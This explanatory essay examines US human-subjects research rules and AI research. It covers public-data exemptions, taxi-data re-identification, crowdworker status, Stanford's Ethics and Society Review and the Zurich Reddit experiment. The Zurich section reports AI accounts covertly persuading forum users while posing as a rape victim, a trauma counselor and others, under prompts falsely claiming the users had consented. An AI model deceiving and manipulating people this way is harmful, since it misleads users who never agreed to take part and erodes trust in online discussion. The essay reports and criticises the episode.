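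A more careful board might have known that the codes were breakable and decided that the drivers were identifiable. It would also have had to decide whether a trip through public streets is private. But even if it found that the study involved human subjects, the study would still have been exempt under the 1991 rule because the file was public. The 2015 draft would have excluded the study, so no board would have seen it.

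Other people learned much more from the file than tipping habits. Once the codes were broken, they could work out a driver's annual income and guess at a home address. A data scientist at Neustar, a data company, combined the ride records with celebrity blogs to follow well-known actors around the city, and predicted where frequent visitors to strip clubs lived. Someone else guessed which drivers were devout Muslims by seeing who stopped at prayer times. Some of these guesses may be wrong, but wrongly identifying a driver can also harm that driver.

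The case is good evidence that public data can reveal things nobody meant to publish, but weaker evidence for more IRB review. Much of the fault lay with the city, which disguised the numbers badly, and releasing city records is not research. The Neustar data scientist worked for a private company, so ending the exemption for public data would probably not have affected that work. Metcalf and Crawford don't report that anyone suffered a concrete injury, though an injured driver might never have learned the cause.

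### The Banksy study

In a 2016 study, Hauge and colleagues tried to confirm the identity of Banksy, a British street artist who keeps his name secret. They used geographic profiling, a statistical method that police use to find serial offenders from the locations of their crimes. The *Daily Mail* newspaper had already named a man as Banksy. The researchers looked up his and his wife's old addresses on the electoral rolls, added places where he had probably gone to school and played football, and compared these with the locations of Banksy's works in London and Bristol. They tested no other suspects. In an ethical note, they said they respected the man's privacy and had "thus only used data in the public domain". Metcalf and Crawford, who chose not to repeat his name, found it hard to see how tracking a man and his family showed respect for their privacy.

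The researchers told Metcalf and Crawford that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford could not see the decision, but they thought the board had probably allowed the study because the data were public. If so, the case supports their complaint about the standard boards apply, but it also shows that sending more studies to boards would achieve little unless that standard changed. A board would have to ask what the researchers would reveal by combining the sources, and be willing to refuse approval.

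Even then, the *Daily Mail* did not need a board's permission to name the man. HHS defended the revised rule's exclusion of journalism and biography by saying that a biographer's duty is to be accurate, not to shield the subject from scrutiny. Hauge and colleagues said that their method could help identify terrorists early. Because that purpose was more general than naming one man, their work would probably have counted as research under the US rule.

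### What changed in the final rule

Computer scientists on the ACM U.S. Public Policy Council (2016) supported the draft's overall goals. EPIC (2016), a privacy group, objected that it repeatedly put research interests ahead of people's privacy and autonomy. In *WPF Files Comments on Federal Proposal for Human Subject Research (Common Rule)*, the World Privacy Forum complained that HHS treated data risk mainly as unauthorized access. That complaint is close to Metcalf and Crawford's second premise, since the people who decoded the taxi file were allowed to download it. According to *Proposed Common Rule Revisions Should Be Withdrawn*, another National Academies panel wanted HHS to withdraw the draft and called for guidance on big data.

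HHS continued the revision but dropped the proposed category of excluded research. It published the final rule in the Federal Register in January 2017, again under the title *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). After delays, institutions had to comply from January 21, 2019.

| Activity | 2015 draft | 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Research on public data | Excluded | Exempt, 46.104(d)(4)(i) |
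| Research on existing or future records, noted without identifiers | Excluded | Exempt, 46.104(d)(4)(ii) |
| Research on health records under the HIPAA privacy rules | Excluded | Exempt, 46.104(d)(4)(iii) |
| Federal research on the government's own records, with privacy safeguards | Excluded | Exempt, 46.104(d)(4)(iv) |
| Journalism, oral history and biography | Excluded | Not research |
| Getting staff to use an accepted practice | Excluded | No special provision |
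| Research on nameless blood and tissue | Covered | Not covered |

The exclusion for accepted practices would have given limited help to hospitals like those in the Michigan catheter project. HHS's example was a practice known to prevent infections from central lines. Without any review, a random half of the participating hospitals could have trained their staff in the practice, and researchers could have compared how often staff in the two groups used it. The exclusion would not have covered measuring whether the practice reduced infections.

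Metcalf and Crawford's main fear partly came true. Research on public data stayed within the Common Rule, but the exemption for it is wider than the 1991 version because it also covers data that do not exist yet. The rule doesn't specify who must decide that a study is exempt. At a university where IRB staff check exemptions, someone can still raise a concern, but the main thing to check under the rule is whether the data are public.

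HHS defended the exemption by arguing that "IRB review would not reduce the risk". This is persuasive when a researcher only counts or summarizes what anyone can look up, but much less so when the researcher produces new information. Nobody could look up the addresses of strip-club customers, for example, until someone worked them out, and a review board could have asked the researcher not to do so.

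The new definition of a human subject partly addresses this. The 1991 rule covered a researcher who "obtains" identifiable private information. The revised rule also covers one who "uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" it. Someone who works out drivers' names from coded taxi records has generated identifiable information, so the drivers are human subjects. HHS had already taken a similar view of blood and tissue under the old rule, so adding "generates" may have mostly clarified the rule rather than changed it. HHS also explained that a researcher generates identifiable information only by actually decoding the data, not by holding data that could be decoded.

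It is unclear how the new word fits with the exemption for public data. Read literally, the exemption applies only if the identifiable information itself is public, which would not cover names that a researcher worked out. But HHS described it as an exemption for research with public information, and a university could take that to include whatever a researcher derives from a public file. The ban on re-identifying people still applies only to researchers whose exemption depends on recording data without identifiers.

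The agencies also required themselves to re-examine what counts as identifiable within a year and at least every four years after that, as the Congressional Research Service notes. They must also assess which techniques can make anonymous data identifiable, and can list those techniques after public comment. Researchers might then need consent, or a board's waiver of it, to use a listed technique. HHS expected whole genome sequencing to be one of the first techniques it considered. These reviews were the most direct answer to Metcalf and Crawford's worry about changing technology, but they depended on the agencies carrying them out. HHS said it had not already concluded that the definition needed to change.

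### Schrag's verdict

Schrag was not satisfied either. He told IRB Advisor, in *The Big Chill* (2017), that the revision helped scholars whose work now fell wholly outside the rule, such as oral historians. For everyone else he saw "little protection from arbitrariness and inconsistency". HHS had suggested requiring every institution to offer an appeal in 2011, then abandoned the idea. Boards still did not have to base their decisions on evidence or share what they learned with other boards. Schrag also maintained that HHS had no legal authority over social science.

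His complaint is compatible with Metcalf and Crawford's, since they worry about studies that no board examines and he worries about how boards treat the studies they do examine. All three could object that a sociologist who records sensitive interviews under people's names needs at least a limited IRB check on privacy, while one who downloads equally sensitive information about named people from a public database needs none.

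Schrag disagrees with Metcalf and Crawford about who should decide whether a project is exempt. Schrag wanted researchers to decide for themselves, so that they would not have to apply to IRB staff. For Metcalf and Crawford, this would remove what may be the last point at which anyone else could question a data project. Schrag was thinking mostly of interviews, where the researcher meets the people at risk, whereas someone analyzing 173 million taxi rides meets none of them and could more easily overlook a danger.

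### Objections to more review of public data

Metcalf and Crawford say that the harms of data analysis are extremely hard to foresee. If so, a board that reads a research plan in advance may miss them. They note that both HHS and the National Academies had suggested an independent body to advise boards on new risks. Such a body would help with known techniques, such as breaking weak codes, but less with unexpected risks that emerge partway through the analysis.

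Boards are also not supposed to weigh some of the harms that worry Metcalf and Crawford. They describe a Brazilian study that matched a financial institution's records with Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit tended to be connected. Lenders could use this to judge applicants by their friends. But that harm would come from applying the findings, and the long-range effects clause excludes such harms from a board's review. A board could ask about leaks of the financial records and little else. Metcalf and Crawford criticize the rule's focus on individual harm, but their remedy of keeping data science under IRBs would not work here without a change to the clause.

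More review could also prevent some useful research. Metcalf and Crawford accept that there is a case for giving academics access to public datasets to understand the risks, and that a study like the Brazilian one could help expose discrimination in lending. Quan (2024) makes a broader argument about government records in *Public Comment from Vincent Quan on Draft CPHS Regulations*, which opposes draft rules in California on behalf of J-PAL North America, an MIT center that evaluates social policy. Quan credits research on such records with improving major public programs, and cites work on the long-run effects of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Quan was especially concerned about a suggestion that researchers get consent from everyone in an existing dataset. Metcalf and Crawford ask for review rather than consent, but a study that loses its exemption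 needs consent unless a board waives it.

Boards would also have to find time to review every harmless study of tipping or traffic alongside drug trials. HHS revised the rule partly because it thought boards already spent too much effort on low-risk work.

A narrower change would avoid most of this burden. HHS could extend the ban on re-identification to public data, so that researchers would need a board's approval before trying to name people in a public file. The tipping study could proceed as before, but a federally funded attempt to name the drivers would need approval. The change would not address the Brazilian study, where the danger comes from what lenders do with a general finding.

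## AI research under the revised rule, 2021 to 2026

In October 2022, SACHRP, the expert committee that had advised HHS on human-subjects research since 2003, gave the department advice on how the revised rule applied to AI. Universities had been required to follow the rule for almost four years, and researchers were already training AI systems on medical records, social media posts and photographs of strangers.

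### SACHRP's opinion

SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) begins with whether building an AI system counts as research. Some people had argued that collecting data only to train or test an algorithm does not aim at generalizable knowledge. SACHRP agreed if researchers will use the algorithm only on the original dataset. If they intend to use it on other people, SACHRP thought the work was like developing a laboratory test and should get the same oversight.

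Most AI research avoids full review because it reuses existing data. SACHRP, the federal advisory committee on human research protections, read the exemptions for public data and for data recorded without identifiers as covering much of this research. A study that reuses data needs review only if the data are not public, the researcher can readily tell whose they are, and neither the HIPAA health-privacy rules nor the Privacy Act, which governs federal records, protects them.

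Even then, review would not add much. SACHRP expected boards to class these studies as minimal risk, since data collection is now part of everyday life. One board member could then approve them under expedited review, and the board would probably waive consent because requiring it would make the research impracticable. The board would still check privacy safeguards and whether subjects were chosen fairly. Researchers who gather new data, for instance while developing a mobile health device, would normally need consent.

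The reasoning about minimal risk oddly lets researchers do more tracking under light review when companies track people more. A board could reasonably object that common risks are not always small.

SACHRP also expected most boards to read the long-range effects clause as excluding group harms such as profiling and the reinforcement of existing bias, which it considered the most important harms of AI research. Consent forms have the same imbalance, because they must describe benefits to the subject "or to others" but risks only to the subject. If volunteers help train a hiring algorithm, the form should mention that the algorithm may help employers fill jobs faster, but it need not mention that the algorithm may screen out other applicants who resemble them.

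SACHRP's example of scraped faces shows how someone can be a human subject and still get no protection. A researcher collects photographs from websites to study human faces in general, with no interest in anyone pictured. The rule covers people "about whom" a researcher obtains information. SACHRP rejected the argument that the photographs are not about the people in them, saying that the rule's wording was not meant to raise that question and that asking it would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. But if the photographs count as public, the research is exempt, or the people pictured may not be human subjects at all because the information isn't private.

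SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. It urged HHS to re-examine what counts as identifiable, which it called overdue, and to define public and private information in a way that suits the internet. It also wanted HHS to weigh harms and benefits to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. It preferred federal action because separate university policies would protect some groups better than others. SACHRP admitted that deciding who speaks for a group would be difficult. Native American tribes can adapt the Common Rule for their own communities, but most groups have no government to do this.

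SACHRP's opinion carefully describes what the rule allows but gives little evidence of how often people are hurt. The only case it names, genomic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, was not an AI project. Its judgment of "not adequately protective" is therefore about gaps in the rule, and SACHRP did not measure the resulting injuries.

### When paid annotators are human subjects

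AI researchers also rely on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to a count cited in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023), 703 papers at the top language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020 used crowdworkers, and only 14 of them mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

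Crowdworkers are clearly human subjects when researchers are studying the workers themselves. In one study, researchers asked each worker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, then analyzed how deception varied with age and gender. The answer is less clear when researchers pay crowdworkers to label the nouns and verbs in a text, because the researchers want to learn about language. Review boards disagree about such cases. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things or policies, not people, may fall outside the rule, whereas Loyola University's guidance covers almost any published project that involves interacting with participants.

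Kaushik and colleagues think that people who only label data are extra research staff. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and they aren't considered human subjects for doing so. If labeling made a crowdworker a human subject, it would also make human subjects of these researchers and of every laboratory assistant who passes data to a colleague.

This reading of the rule is convincing, but it leaves the workers with only employment law, which gives independent contractors little protection. Some of the work is unpleasant. In one project, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train it to behave better. On this view, the crowdworkers may not have been human subjects, in which case no board would have had to ask how the task affected them.

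The same view opens a loophole. The rule covers a researcher who gets information about people by interacting with them and then "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. Two teams can divide these steps:

1. The first team pays crowdworkers to write questions, trains a model on the questions, and publishes the data with codes in place of the workers' names. It has analyzed only the questions, so it may not need review.
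2. The second team downloads the data and studies the workers, for example by training a model to predict which of them wrote a given text. It has never dealt with the workers and can't identify them, so it may not need review either.

A team that both collected a dataset and analyzed the workers behind it would have needed to go to its IRB. In practice, separate teams have done the two parts. A group led by Geva analyzed the workers behind datasets that other researchers had published. A single team could also split the work by submitting the two parts as separate projects. The result resembles Grimmelmann's "IRB laundering", except that no private company is involved and it can happen without anyone intending to avoid review, since researchers in this field often think of new questions after the data exist.

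Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the rule's list of verbs, so that the first team would need approval before publishing data that others could use to study the workers. They also want boards to consider related projects together, to catch a single team that splits its work. Adding the verb is simple, but reviewing related projects together requires researchers to predict questions that they tend to come up with later.

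Closing the loophole would bring modest benefits, because much of this research would be exempt even if it counted as human-subjects research. The change would matter most where the task could upset workers or the data could embarrass them. In the chatbot project, for example, someone could have used the data to work out which workers were best at offensive language.

### The federal position in December 2026

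SACHRP addressed its recommendations to the HHS secretary, and Kaushik and colleagues asked OHRP to explain what makes information "about" a person. Neither has led to a change in the rule, and its provisions on identifiability, public data and long-range effects still date from 2017. HHS terminated SACHRP in March 2025. OHRP has also lost its director and other staff, and in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service raised questions for Congress about the system.

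Boards can still consult the 2022 opinion, although it was never binding. SACHRP approved it six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it deals almost entirely with data about people. It barely covers studies in which an AI talks with participants. SACHRP no longer exists, so it cannot update the opinion.

Some attempts to adapt review to AI have come from health research. Eto and colleagues proposed reviewing AI projects in stages, so that a board would ask different questions about a tool in development than about one already in use with patients. The World Health Organization published a report on the subject in September 2026. Staged review suits a medical tool that moves gradually from old records to the clinic, but it helps less with a dataset that anyone can download and use for another purpose.

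### Conditions set by conferences and funders

Conferences and funders can impose their own conditions without waiting for HHS. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist with every paper. Its ethics code requires them to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and to follow their institution's review process if people interact with the researchers or with a technical system. Where no formal process exists, they can use an informal equivalent, such as review by their peers.

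*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) includes the checklist with the researchers' answers. One question covers the instructions given to participants and details of their pay. Another covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether they obtained IRB approval or its equivalent. Ariel and Laban paid two people £9 an hour to score chatbots' advice, with approval from a university ethics committee in Israel. Their study shows how hard it is to apply Kaushik and colleagues' distinction. The scores were about the chatbots, but the researchers also measured how well the two scorers agreed, which is information about the scorers.

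The checklist applies to company researchers whom the Common Rule does not cover, and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if its authors break the code. But companies that publish nothing do not have to complete the checklist, and those that do publish may be able to rely on an informal review by their own staff.

Another weakness is that authors fill in the checklist after they have done the work. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a scheme at Stanford University that starts earlier. Applicants for grants from the university's institute for human-centered AI must write a statement on their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and on how they will reduce those risks. At least two faculty members read each statement, one from a field close to the project and one from elsewhere. The institute doesn't release the money until this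 Ethics and Society Review is complete. Stanford's scheme considers group harms when awarding grants, which SACHRP later wanted HHS to do on a larger scale.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a further response, and eventually supported every project. It raised a new issue with 26 of the 35 small projects. The most common topics were as follows.

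| Issue | Projects where researchers raised it | Projects where the panel raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel was more likely than the researchers to raise harm to particular groups, a kind of harm most IRBs would leave out. For example, one team wanted to build AI tutors to keep students enrolled. The panel pointed out that the software might learn to focus on students likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity and to test the system on diverse groups.

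Other commitments were weaker. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work acknowledged that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. The panel eventually accepted the team's promise to explain the design's privacy features in every paper. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they wouldn't stop an employer from using the sensors this way.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and heard back from 23. All were willing to go through the review again, though among those the panel had not asked for a further response, 37 percent would do so only if required. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced their project's design. The published version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for that figure. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name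 a specific change they had made. One complained that answering the panel's last questions felt like busywork.

These results are encouraging but cannot show that the review made the research safer. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and surveyed researchers only afterwards, so they don't know what those researchers would have done without the review. Some researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review. The survey also measured opinions and plans, not harm. One medical researcher said the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its dangers. Tapscott's objection to IRBs, that their verdicts reflect their members' views, applies at least as strongly to a panel that judges effects on society.

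The scheme has nevertheless lasted. By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals representing over $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*. In that response, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) urged the National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking. The review was still compulsory for grants due in August 2026, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. Researchers who don't want the review can look for money elsewhere, which protects academic freedom but limits what the panel can prevent.

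### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows what can happen when a review committee cannot use funding or the law to enforce its advice. Swiss rules applied, so the case is evidence about prior review in general, not about the Common Rule.

The researchers used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025 the team secretly posted AI-written comments and counted the deltas they received. Its own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the AI, which the team assigned to posts at random. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate AI had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.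 The third had been trained on comments that had won deltas. The team said a researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

The AI commented on 1,061 posts, and the team analyzed the 478 that were not later deleted. The version given personal details earned deltas for 18 percent of its comments, the version given only the post for 17 percent, and the version trained on past comments for 9 percent. About 3 percent of human comments earned deltas.

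The comparison with humans was not randomized. The AI answered only posts that needed no knowledge of recent events, and the team discarded more than half the posts, which could also have skewed the result. The comparison between versions is sounder and suggests that profiling people made little or no difference. The researchers therefore learned little from the most intrusive part of the study, although they could not have known this in advance.

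The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject's importance justified it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

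A faculty ethics committee had considered the project beforehand. The team wrote in its summary that the committee approved it. But according to the university's account, reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its recommendations were not legally binding, and the researchers did not heed them, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*. Blonski, a data protection official, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she did not know whether the university, its faculty or individual researchers acting on their own had conducted the study.

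The committee had thus identified two of the main problems with the Reddit study in advance, which counts in favor of prior review. No board had weighed the risks to users in the Facebook study. The Reddit committee could not enforce its advice, whereas a US board could have made that advice a condition of approval, though it too would have depended on the researchers to keep their word.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that in judging the study she would have asked whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified going without consent. She would also have required the moderators' permission and a message afterwards that let participants withdraw their data. Most of this resembles the US conditions for waiving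 consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used another method, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That avoids deceiving anyone, but it can't show how people respond in a live argument.

Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have foreseen it. AI experiments are generally difficult to review in advance because the plan doesn't contain what the AI will say. A board could forbid the AI to claim personal experiences, or require researchers to stop and report if it does. The Zurich researchers said they had read every comment before it appeared, so they could have stopped the false identities themselves.

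The experiment may also have damaged the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research on online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. The long-range effects clause would not stop a US board from considering that loss of trust, since it comes from the experiment itself, not from applying its findings. But the rule requires boards to weigh risks to subjects, and most of the forum's readers were not subjects.

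The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, but that the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. This coordination could give moderators a veto, much like the one Schrag criticized when Canada required band councils' approval for interviews. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first but would not accept the manipulation of their members.
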